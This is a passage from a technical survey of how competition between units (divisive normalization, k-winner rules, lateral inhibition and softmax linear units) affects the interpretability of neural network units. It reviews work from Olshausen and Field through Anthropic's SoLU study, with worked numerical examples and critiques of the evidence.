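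Training also made the activations sparser. Their kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20, and their average entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. But the network reconstructed the images imperfectly, with an error equal to 10% of their variance. Olshausen and Field didn't ask people to interpret the units, but it is easy to see roughly what a unit with an edge-like pattern represents. It is less clear whether the same method would work for more abstract features, and they left the more complex cells at later stages of the visual system as an open problem.

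### Inhibition in proportion to overlap

Minimising E makes units inhibit each other in proportion to how much their patterns overlap. The overlap of two patterns is their dot product, φᵢ·φⱼ, found by multiplying the patterns pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Olshausen and Field's equation for the activations already contained this inhibition. In 2008, Christopher Rozell and colleagues turned the idea into a circuit called the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, which changes at a rate proportional to

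φᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)aⱼ

where the sum covers all the other units. The first term is the unit's pre-activation, which measures how well its pattern matches the input. In one version of the circuit, a unit's activation is zero until its state exceeds a threshold λ, and above that it is uᵢ − λ. Inactive units therefore don't inhibit anyone, and units whose patterns don't overlap never inhibit each other directly.

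Suppose three units have the patterns (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two overlap by 0.8, and the third overlaps with neither. The input (2, 0, 1) is the first pattern at strength 2 plus the third at strength 1, with none of the second.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Divisive normalization (n = 2, σ = 1) | Two strongest units kept | Overlap-based inhibition (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
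| 1 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.9 |

The second unit has a large pre-activation only because its pattern resembles the first unit's. With overlap-based inhibition, the first unit reduces the second unit's state to 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.9, or 0.08, which is below the threshold. The first and third units stay active and represent both patterns in the input, each slightly weakened by the threshold.

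The other two rules use only the sizes of the responses, not what the units represent. Divisive normalization leaves the second unit more active than the third. Keeping the two strongest units is worse, because it keeps two responses to the same thing and discards the only response to the other. Training could reduce the problem by making the patterns overlap less, but some overlap is unavoidable when there are more patterns than input dimensions. Olshausen and Field studied this situation in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), and superposition creates it too. Sparse autoencoders later applied the same idea of an oversized dictionary to language model activations.

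Overlap-based inhibition has to settle over many steps for each input, whereas divisive normalization or a winner rule needs only one pass. It also needs a connection between every pair of overlapping units. And it makes silence harder to interpret, because a unit can be silent even when the input matches its pattern if another unit matches better.

### Normalization in image networks

Researchers added divisive normalization to deep image networks mainly to improve accuracy or make training easier. The best-known studies did not measure whether individual units became easier to interpret.

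AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, used a version called local response normalization. Its designers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, divided each activation by

(2 + 0.0001 × the sum of squared activations)^0.75

The sum covered up to five neighbouring filters at the same position in the image. With these constants, the competition was weak unless activations were large. Compared with dividing by the constant alone, five units with activations of 14 each would reduce the outputs by about 4%, while five with activations of 141 each would make them almost four times smaller.

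Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that normalization reduced top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong) by 1.4 percentage points and top-5 error (the share for which all of its top five guesses were wrong) by 1.2 points. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, normalization reduced the error from 13% to 11%.

The benefit did not carry over to every network. In 2014, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tested the same operation in an 11-layer network on ImageNet. The network's first guess was wrong 29.6% of the time without it and 29.7% with it. They therefore left it out of their deeper networks, noting that it used extra memory and time.

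*Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2016) showed that several popular normalization methods can be written as the same operation over different pools of activations. Each method subtracts an average and divides by the square root of σ² plus an average of squares. In layer normalization, the pool is the whole layer, while in the paper's version of divisive normalization it is a local neighbourhood of units. Batch normalization pools each unit's activations across examples, so different units don't compete.

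On CIFAR-10, batch normalization raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 75.7% to 78.1%. But weight decay and dropout, two standard methods of preventing overfitting, raised it to 78.0% without any normalization. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, batch normalization had a clearer advantage, raising accuracy from 44.1% to 48.1%. Ren and colleagues found that divisive normalization performed about as well as batch normalization in image classification, and better in recurrent language models and in sharpening low-resolution images.

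Their best versions also included a penalty on activity before normalization. This penalty improved every method they tried, so the gains can't all be due to division. It also made the filters' responses less correlated but, as with Schwartz and Simoncelli's model, lower correlation doesn't show that each filter had one meaning.

In 2022, Michelle Miller and colleagues tested divisive normalization with learned parameters in AlexNet. They arranged the filters in a line, and filters closer together suppressed each other more. Adding this to networks with no other normalization, or with batch or group normalization, generally improved accuracy by one to two percentage points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Also in 2022, Andrew Cirincione and colleagues found that divisive normalization made image networks more robust to common image corruptions.

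Miller and colleagues also found that divisive normalization made activity sparser in the layers where they applied it, whereas the standard methods made it less sparse. They examined the filters in the first layer, which are the easiest to interpret by eye, and measured how coarse or fine the filters' patterns were. They did not measure whether each filter detected a single kind of thing.

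## k-winner networks trained by gradient descent (2013–2021)

From 2013, several groups built hard winner rules into networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but the groups reported little about what single units represented.

### How an error passes through a hard choice

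Backpropagation requires the derivative of each unit's output with respect to its pre-activation. A winner rule has this derivative everywhere except at exact ties, because a small enough change in the pre-activations doesn't change which units win. The derivative is 1 for winners, whose output equals their pre-activation, and 0 for losers, whose output stays at zero. The error therefore passes back unchanged through the winners and stops at the losers.

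Suppose two units compete and receive the input (1, 2). Unit 1 has weights (1, 1) and a pre-activation of 3, while unit 2 has weights (0.5, 1) and a pre-activation of 2.5. Unit 1 wins, and the network outputs 3. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for unit 1's weights is 2 × (1, 2), or (2, 4). With a learning rate of 0.1, unit 1's weights become (0.8, 0.6) and its pre-activation falls to 2.0. The gradient was calculated with unit 1 fixed as the winner, but unit 2 now wins with its unchanged 2.5, so the network outputs 2.5 instead of 2.0.

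In competitive learning, the winner's weights always move towards the input, but gradient descent can move them away from it if the winner's output is too large. As a result, a unit's weights no longer show its typical input as they did in the 1980s, when this was the main reason units were easy to interpret.

### One winner in every pair

In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues divided each layer into blocks of two units. The unit with the larger pre-activation passes it on, and the other outputs zero. There is no other activation function, so if both pre-activations are negative, the winner's output is negative too.

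A network with three layers of 500 blocks misclassified 1.28% of the test images in MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Earlier papers had reported error rates for ReLU networks of 1.43% without dropout (switching off random units during training), 1.30% with dropout in the hidden layers, and 1.1% with dropout on the input as well.

Another experiment tested forgetting. The networks learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, and were then retested on 0 to 4 with their original output weights restored. The error on 0 to 4 rose from 1.55% to 6.12% in the winner-take-all network, and from 1.30% to 16.63% in a ReLU network. The winner-take-all network may have forgotten less because the two groups of digits used partly different units, so learning the second group left many of the first group's weights unchanged.

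Srivastava and colleagues recorded, for each digit, the units that were active on at least 90% of its examples. They reported evidence that different sets of units respond to different inputs. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) proposed more generally that similar inputs activate similar sets of units, and linked this to older work on competitive learning. It also counted ReLU layers as locally competitive, although ReLU units do not affect one another's outputs.

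This is evidence about sets of units, and a set can identify a digit even if no single unit in it has a meaning alone.

### How k sets the grain

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the k-winners rule to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from the activations of a hidden layer. For an input x, the network:

1. computes the pre-activations z = Wᵀx + b
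2. keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero
3. reconstructs the input as Wz + b′

Because the network encodes and decodes with the same weights W, the pattern a unit responds to is also the pattern it adds to the reconstruction. Anyone can view this pattern as a small image, which restores some of the readability of competitive learning.

In a network of 1,000 units trained on MNIST, the size of the patterns depended on k. At k = 100, they were very local pieces of strokes. At k = 40, the strokes were longer. At k = 10, the patterns were so global that they no longer divided a digit into parts. The patterns grow as k falls because each winner must account for more of the image. If a digit has 150 dark pixels and the patterns don't overlap, each of 100 winners supplies 1.5 pixels on average, each of 10 winners supplies 15, and a single winner would have to supply all 150. In Rumelhart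 and Zipser's experiment with letter pairs, the number of units determined whether a unit stood for a letter or a pair, whereas here the number of units was fixed and only k changed the size of the patterns.

Makhzani and Frey then trained a simple linear classifier on the activations. It made the fewest errors at an intermediate k:

| Input to the classifier | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% |
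| Best rival autoencoder | 1.60% |
| k = 40 | 1.54% |
| k = 25 | 1.35% |
| k = 10 | 2.10% |

The best result came from training with 25 winners and keeping 75 at test time. The advantage disappeared when Makhzani and Frey then trained the whole network with labels. The error was 1.08%, compared with 1.05% for an autoencoder trained with dropout.

The best k for a classifier need not be the best for interpretability. Short strokes and whole digits are both recognisable, so choosing k partly means choosing which of them the units will describe. The evidence comes only from looking at the patterns, which works because the inputs are images but wouldn't work for a unit deep inside a language model, where there is no picture to inspect.

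Makhzani and Frey also proved when a winner rule finds the right units. Suppose the input is a sum of k patterns, each of length 1, with strengths between z_min and z_max. The k largest pre-activations are sure to belong to those patterns if

kμ ≤ z_min / (2z_max)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two patterns in the layer. In the earlier example in which keeping the two strongest units picked a wrong one, the strengths were 2 and 1, so the formula allows an overlap of at most 0.125. The actual overlap was 0.8. For 25 equally strong patterns, the limit is 0.02. The rule can succeed when the condition fails, but the guarantee clearly demands patterns that are almost perpendicular.

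"k-Sparse Autoencoders" (2013) argues that training must produce sufficiently distinct patterns, because the network learns to reconstruct its inputs from the winning units. But a good reconstruction shows only that the winners are enough to rebuild the image. Other patterns might describe the image's parts better.

Small values of k also brought back dead units. Early in training, a few units responded to groups of similar images, much as in k-means, and the others received no gradient. Makhzani and Frey therefore started with k = 100 and lowered it steadily to its target value, such as 15, over the first half of training.

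*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) kept only the strongest few per cent of each unit's activations across a batch of inputs, so every unit was active for some inputs. Because each activation was compared only with the same unit's activations on other inputs, the units didn't compete with one another, even though their activity was sparse.

### Boosting units that rarely win

In *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019), Ahmad and Scheinkman used k-winner layers to make networks more resistant to noise. They argued that two sparse patterns rarely overlap much by chance. In a layer of 1,000 units, a random pattern with 500 active units has a better than even chance of sharing at least 12 units with a given pattern of 24. If the random pattern has only 24 active units, the chance is less than one in a trillion. A sparse pattern can therefore lose half its units to noise and still be hard to confuse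 with another.

The argument works best if all units are used about equally, so Ahmad and Scheinkman boosted units that rarely won. For each unit, the network keeps a running average d of how often it wins. It then multiplies the unit's pre-activation by

b = e^(β(k/n − d))

where n is the number of units and β sets the strength of the boost. The boosted values determine the winners, but the winners output their original pre-activations.

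One of their networks for MNIST had a hidden layer of 700 units with k = 100, so each unit was meant to win 14.3% of the time. With β = 1.5, a unit that never wins has a boost of 1.24, and one that wins half the time has a boost of 0.59. The unit that never wins would then beat the other even if its pre-activation were 1.0 and the other's were 2.0.

Like the "conscience" of the 1980s, boosting does not adjust for how common a feature is. A unit that detects something present in 1% of images would get a boost until it also won on other images, which could give it a second meaning. No boost in this layer can exceed 1.24, which limits the effect. Ahmad and Scheinkman did not examine what the units responded to.

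They did measure accuracy and resistance to noise. The noise score is the number of correct answers across 11 noise levels. For images, these range from no noise to half the pixels replaced with near-white ones, and sound has an equivalent range.

| Task | Network | Accuracy without noise | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 97,040 |
| MNIST | k-winners | 99.09% | 103,764 |
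| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 96.37% | 8,730 |
| Spoken digits | k-winners | 96.65% | 11,233 |

On MNIST, the k-winner network was right 94% of the time across all noise levels, compared with 88% for the ordinary network. Most of its hidden layer's connections were also missing, but this alone didn't explain the benefit, since a version with the same sparse connections and no winner rule in that layer scored only 70,566. In principle, the speech network needed 10 to 20 times fewer multiplications between its layers, but the software of the time couldn't exploit this, so the network ran no faster.

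### Do selective units help?

The k-winner experiments tested whether winner rules preserve accuracy. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked whether image networks benefit from units that respond mainly to one class. Earlier studies had mostly switched off selective units in trained networks, which shows how much a network depends on those units after training but not whether it needed to learn them.

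Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

(highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They added the mean selectivity of all units to the training loss with an adjustable weight, so that they could push it up or down. (A unit here is a whole convolutional filter, averaged over the image.)

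| Network and images | Change in mean selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

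Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tried had a significant effect on accuracy, and the largest cut it to about 25%. Dead units did not explain the loss, and neither did sparse activity, since most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had fallen substantially.

Reducing the selectivity of single units could simply move it into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching for the weighted combination with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as they reduced single-unit selectivity, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed.

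The main objection is that class selectivity is a poor stand-in for interpretability. Consider three imaginary units in a network for CIFAR-10, whose classes include four furry animals:

| Unit | Classes with an average response of 1 (others 0) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Detects fur | Cat, deer, dog, horse | 0.5 |
| Detects cats and trucks | Cat, truck | 0.8 |
| Detects vertical edges | All ten | 0 |

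The polysemantic unit gets the highest score, while the edge detector, which has one clear meaning, gets zero. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledged that a unit with some information about many classes would score low. They also cited a 2019 paper by Ella Gale and colleagues whose title describes selectivity metrics as misleading.

The experiment therefore shows that forcing units to single out classes harms performance, at least in these networks. It doesn't measure the effect of giving each unit one meaning. The harm can't come only from demanding class detectors in early layers, which would otherwise detect edges and textures, because applying the pressure to just the first three or the last three layers gave similar results.

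### Suppressing monosemantic units in a language model

In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) observed that units in larger language models tend to be less monosemantic, and hypothesised that this helps the models perform better. If so, suppressing monosemantic units might improve a small model.

Each activation's score was its squared distance from the unit's average, divided by the unit's variance. Training penalised the top 2% of scores in two middle layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on three question-answering tests was 1.7% to 2.3% higher than that of the ordinary models when the prompt contained no examples, and 1.0% to 4.7% higher when it contained five.

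These gains are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Each model had only a tenth of its usual training, and the main results are single scores without error ranges. Dropout produced the same 1.7% gain in the 410-million-parameter model when it was tested without examples. On ARC-Challenge, one of the tests, all the models scored below 25%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

It is also unclear whether the penalty targeted monosemantic units. Wang and colleagues showed that units known to detect a feature, such as Python code, score highly when that feature is present. But any rare, strong activation scores highly, even if the unit fires on several unrelated phrases. They also applied the penalty to the outputs of whole transformer blocks rather than to the hidden units of the MLPs. If those outputs are the residual stream, the architecture gives their individual axes no special role.

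### Lateral inhibition in recent image classifiers

Lateral inhibition, the suppression of a unit by its neighbours, has also returned in image networks that aim to be explainable. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, multiplied each pre-activation by one plus its softmax share among the filters at the same position. For example, pre-activations of (2, 1, 0) become (3.33, 1.24, 0). If the first pre-activation rises to 3, the second unit's output falls from 1.24 to 1.11. The competition is weak because the multiplier always lies between 1 and 2.

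On CIFAR-10, this layer raised the accuracy of three networks by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Results on MNIST were mixed. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras let weight decay differ between the networks with and without the layer, so the inhibition may not account for all of the gains.

To explain a prediction, they ranked the strongest units at each position, grouped the rankings into at most 96 recurring patterns, and used the patterns to predict the network's answer. On MNIST, predictions from the first level's patterns matched the network's answer 9.8% of the time, no better than chance, while predictions from the eighth and last level's patterns matched it 99.6% of the time. These figures measure how well combinations of units predict the output, and give little information about what any single unit means.

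Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, compared lateral inhibition with other mechanisms for helping networks generalise after they have memorised their training examples. The tests used two artificial problems rather than images. Homeostasis, which regulates how much each unit is used, helped most. Lateral inhibition was among the mechanisms with smaller or less consistent effects.

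*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) uses a fixed rule based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off depending on their eight neighbours. The average input around a unit's position determines whether the network keeps the unit's activation. Cohen and Gilmore call this lateral inhibition in a broad sense. But the rule depends on the layer's input, not on other units' activations, so raising one unit's pre-activation doesn't lower another's output.

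Their main test of interpretability was saliency, which measures how strongly the score for the correct class responds to a small change in each pixel. In a convolutional network on MNIST, saliency per pixel was typically about 13 times higher on the digit than off it, compared with 3 times without the rule.

Saliency can be misleading, so Cohen and Gilmore also replaced pixels with noise. Noise on the digit cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 60.5%, while the same amount on the background left it at 96.3%. Without the rule, accuracy was 74.4% with noise on the digit and 67.0% with noise on the background. This is good evidence that the convolutional network with the rule relied on the digit. The fully connected network's saliency also fell on the digit, but it failed the same check because noise on the background lowered its accuracy more than noise on the digit did.

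The rule made the convolutional network much more resistant to noise in general, but it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on clean MNIST images and by a few points on some harder datasets. The fully connected network lost up to five points, while a larger residual network gained 0.8 points.

The rule ties a hidden unit to a place in the image, but not to any particular shape or object. In the fully connected network, where each hidden unit has a position on the image grid, about 70% of the strongly correlated pairs of units were within two pixels of each other, compared with 2% without the rule. Cohen and Gilmore found that blending a blurred copy of the input into each layer had much the same effect.

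## Softmax linear units in language models (2022)

Most of the winner rules of the 2010s were tested on images, and their designers rarely measured what single units represented. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built competition into language models specifically to make their MLP units easier to interpret.

They replaced GeLU, a common activation function in transformers. GeLU is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It leaves large pre-activations almost unchanged and shrinks strongly negative ones to nearly zero. Like ReLU units, GeLU units don't compete. The softmax linear unit puts softmax in place of the sigmoid:

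SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all the layer's pre-activations, and the function multiplies each by its softmax value. A sigmoid in effect compares a pre-activation with zero, whereas softmax compares it with every other pre-activation in the layer.

### Why concentrated activity survives

Elhage and colleagues illustrated the function with three examples from a layer of four units. The table gives the outputs to two decimal places, and its last column compares the length of the output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) with the length of the input.

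| Pre-activations | Softmax shares | SoLU outputs | Length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 46% |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 95% |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 25% |

In the first example, the two strong units reduce the two weak ones almost to zero. In the second, a feature on a single unit takes nearly the whole share and keeps nearly all its strength. In the third, four units carry the feature equally, so each gets a quarter of the share and shrinks to a quarter of its size. This shrinkage comes from the even spread, not from the vector's shorter length, since (2, 2, 2, 2) is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0) and also keeps only 25% of its length.

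Training should therefore favour features that line up with individual units, because the network can pass these on at full strength. A unit's output also grows more than proportionally with its pre-activation. If one unit's pre-activation doubles from 2 to 4 while the other three stay at zero, its output rises from 1.42 to 3.79.

The competition also affects features that each have their own unit. In the first example, each of the two strong units outputs only about half its pre-activation because the other is also strong, even if both features are present. If the third pre-activation rises from 4 to 5, the first unit's output falls from 1.91 to 1.05. In general, the outputs add up to a weighted average of the pre-activations, so their total can never exceed the largest pre-activation, and a layer that has to represent many features at once must represent each of them weakly.

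A unit's share of the softmax also depends on the layer's width. In a layer of 4,096 units, a unit with a pre-activation of 4 would get a share of only 1.3% if all the others were at 0, and it would need a pre-activation of about 8.3 to get half. For their larger models, Elhage and colleagues split the softmax into blocks so that each processor could handle its own units. Units therefore competed only within a block, which made little difference to performance or interpretability in informal tests.

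### The cost, before and after LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU made units look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Under the illustrative scaling law given earlier, shrinking a billion-parameter model by that much increases its loss by 0.07 to 0.14 nats. Performance dropped more in larger models. Elhage and colleagues noted that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a drop. They also thought companies would be reluctant to adopt a design that made a given level of performance much more expensive, since the largest models already cost millions of dollars to train.

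They then added a LayerNorm between the SoLU and the MLP's second matrix multiplication, and the drop in performance practically disappeared. They suspected this was partly because LayerNorm enlarges the activations that SoLU has shrunk, which allows superposition again. In a quick hackathon study of a one-layer model, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) found no compelling evidence of this.

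The main comparison covered models with 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. At every size, the model with SoLU and LayerNorm performed as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. For the largest model, the figure was 1.01. Differences this small are probably noise. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

Elhage and colleagues also ran seven sets of tests on particular skills. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. The two designs did about equally well on most of the other tests. If competition had squeezed out rare features, the SoLU models might recall facts less well, but a difference on one test is weak evidence that this happened.

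The comparison may slightly understate SoLU's performance, because the SoLU models used training settings chosen for the ordinary design. But the ordinary models had no extra LayerNorm. If LayerNorm would have improved them too, the comparison understates how much SoLU itself reduces performance.

### Smaller studies of the cost

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, found a similar pattern in German-to-English translation. They replaced ReLU in the MLPs with plain softmax, which outputs the shares without multiplying them by the pre-activations. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 34.22 to 33.08. Adding a LayerNorm after the MLP brought it back to 34.21.

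They attributed the drop mainly to scale. With softmax, the variance of the MLP's output was only 1% of the variance of the residual stream it was added to, compared with 27% for ReLU, so the MLP had little influence. Scale may also explain some of SoLU's original performance loss, in which case the 30–50% figure overstates how much superposition helped the models.

LayerNorm did not fully close the gap with ReLU in the widest layers that Shen and colleagues tested, which had 3,072 or 4,096 units. They found that 0.2% of the units received over 85% of the total share, and suggested that the rest got too little gradient to learn well. The SoLU models did not have this shortfall at much larger sizes, but they used a different function, and in the larger models units competed within blocks.

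Two models can score equally and still carry different information internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested this by stitching small SoLU and GeLU models together. They ran the early layers of one model, passed the residual stream through a trained linear map, and fed the result into the later layers of the other. The models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters.

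At every layer Brown and colleagues tried, the loss was higher when a SoLU model fed a GeLU model than the other way round. They conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that later layers receive less of the useful information. Some of the asymmetry could also come from the receiving half. When both halves came from the same model, stitching worked less well for GeLU than for SoLU, which suggests that the later layers of a GeLU model are harder to feed through a trained map. Stitching the two designs together worked worse than either of these baselines, so they seem to represent some things differently. Brown and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in much larger models.

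### The rating study

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made units more interpretable in models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. For each size, they rated 60 random units from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model. They used the blinded test described earlier, in which a rater takes a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explains at least 80% of a unit's strongest activations.

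In models with up to 40 layers (12 billion parameters), evaluators judged about 35% of the ordinary units and 60% of the SoLU units interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%.

With 60 units of each kind, chance typically shifts the difference between two models by about 9 percentage points. A gap of about 25 points that recurs across four model sizes is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap at 64 layers is 25 units against 20, which could easily be due to chance.

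Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit shrank. They suggested that units in larger models might represent more sophisticated ideas, which are harder to recognise in two minutes. But the pass rate for ordinary units was about the same at 64 layers as in smaller models, so this explanation works only if the added difficulty mainly affected SoLU units. They also suggested that something about training very deep models weakens the effect. Either way, the study gives little reason to expect a large benefit in models of 50 billion parameters or more.

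SoLU accounted for only part of the gain. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. This control again covered only 60 units, so LayerNorm's true share of the gain could be well above or below half.

The raters disagreed about the size of the effect. All three passed about 60% of SoLU units, but one passed fewer ordinary units than the others, so the gain was about 40 percentage points for that rater and about 20 for the other two. After the ratings were unblinded, the stricter rater turned out to be less willing to ignore weak activations. The passages showed activations before LayerNorm, where SoLU shrinks the weak ones, so this rater would have seen less to object to in SoLU units. The larger gain therefore doesn't establish that SoLU helps more by a stricter standard.

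The passages also included few counterexamples. If a unit fired on some names of fruit but not others, a rater who saw only the passages where it fired could still call it a fruit unit.

### Units that the models revealed

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models informally. The best-supported example is a unit in the one-layer model that fires on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In a one-layer model, a unit's output weights show almost directly which next tokens it makes more likely. This unit made random-looking fragments of mixed-case text more likely and common English words less likely, which matches the text that activated it.

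An ordinary one-layer model gives a useful but uncontrolled contrast. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a base64 unit in a model with 512 ReLU units. The closest match also responded to computer code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

In larger SoLU models, three units in early layers fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but none of them fired on the English word. A unit in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. In the last layers, some units helped to spell out words. One fired on the token "n" and made "app" more likely next, as in "nappies".

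Some units also became more specific as models grew. A small model had one unit for hexadecimal text (numbers written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F), while a larger one had separate units for particular hexadecimal characters. Rumelhart and Zipser saw something similar in 1985, when adding units turned detectors of single letters into detectors of pairs of letters.

Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with the early MLP layers of ordinary models, despite considerable effort, so these finds were useful in practice. But they chose the examples by hand, and said they weren't very confident in most of their interpretations.

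### A toy experiment with the opposite result

In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* (2023), Lad and Kostolansky compared SoLU with five other activation functions in tiny networks and found it was one of the worst. The networks were trained to compress a list of independent features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. With ten features and five dimensions, SoLU produced superposition no matter how rare the features were. With GeLU, each dimension generally represented at most two features, one of them dominant.

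In a larger version with 200 features and 20 dimensions, the measured number of features per dimension was nearly 20 for SoLU when features were rare. This can't be a literal count, because there were only ten features for every dimension. The measure probably also reflects the size of the weights.

The experiment provides little evidence about SoLU in a language model, because it applied the activation function to the rebuilt features and not to the compressed layer. The competing units were the outputs, each of which was supposed to match a separate feature. SoLU is badly suited to this task because its outputs can't add up to more than the largest pre-activation, so outputting 1 for three features at once requires a pre-activation of at least 3. Lad and Kostolansky acknowledged that the function didn't fit the task. The compressed layer had no activation function, so nothing encouraged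 features to line up with its axes. The networks also had no LayerNorm.

### The later warning about the measure

Elhage and colleagues explained in a later note about their rating that they had hoped a unit with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least once researchers start designing models so that units have one meaning when strongly active.

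Like divisive normalization, SoLU can make a unit look purer without any change in its incoming weights. Suppose feature A drives only the first of four units, giving pre-activations of (4, 0, 0, 0), while feature B drives all four, giving (4, 4, 4, 4). With GeLU, the first unit's activation is about 4 for both features, so the examples that activate it most strongly are a mix of A and B, and a rater would probably fail it. With SoLU, its activation is 3.79 for A and 1 for B. The unit now passes because its strongest activations all come from examples of A, although it still responds to B.

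The measured gain from 35% to 60% could therefore include some units that really specialised and others that only looked cleaner at the top of their range, and the study can't separate the two. According to the note, the strongest examples show that a unit may represent one feature more strongly than the others.

Bricken and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, changed the method for this reason. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal bands and had a blinded rater judge examples from across the range. The median unit in their ordinary one-layer model scored zero, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The models and scoring rules differed, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 35% pass rate for ordinary units in the SoLU study, but it suggests the older test was much more lenient.

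More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared units in Google's Gemma 3 4B with the entries of a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP using a few active entries at a time. The units were about as coherent as the transcoder's entries when judged by their strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation.

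## How features escape the competition (2022–2023)

The LayerNorm that restored the SoLU models' performance also partly reverses SoLU's effect on the activations. Features that SoLU suppressed can return at full strength after the LayerNorm, but the researchers who rated the units didn't examine the activations at that point. Networks also have other ways to keep features that competition should have removed. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic concluded that a unit could have several meanings even if it was the only one active.

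### How LayerNorm cancels the softmax

LayerNorm recentres the activations and divides them by their standard deviation, so doubling every activation leaves its output unchanged. (It then applies a learned scale and offset to each unit, which don't affect the argument.) SoLU's softmax divides all the units' outputs by one number, the total of the exponentials. LayerNorm therefore cancels this division, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out:

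LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The following table compares a feature on a single unit with a feature spread over four.

| | Feature on one unit | Feature spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) |
| Length after SoLU | 3.79 | 0.63 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
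| Length after LayerNorm | 2 | 2 |

SoLU leaves the concentrated feature six times as strong as the spread-out one, but LayerNorm then rescales both to the same length, and the spread-out feature ends up exactly as it was before SoLU. LayerNorm removes a spread-out feature only if it has the same activation on every unit, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), because subtracting the average then leaves nothing. A network can easily avoid this pattern in a layer with thousands of units.

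The function x · exp(x) acts on each unit separately, so the softmax adds no competition to what the rest of the network receives. The only remaining competition is weak and comes from LayerNorm, although the exponential still favours concentrated features. Elhage and colleagues noted that one could train a model with x · exp(x) and switch to SoLU afterwards without changing its outputs.

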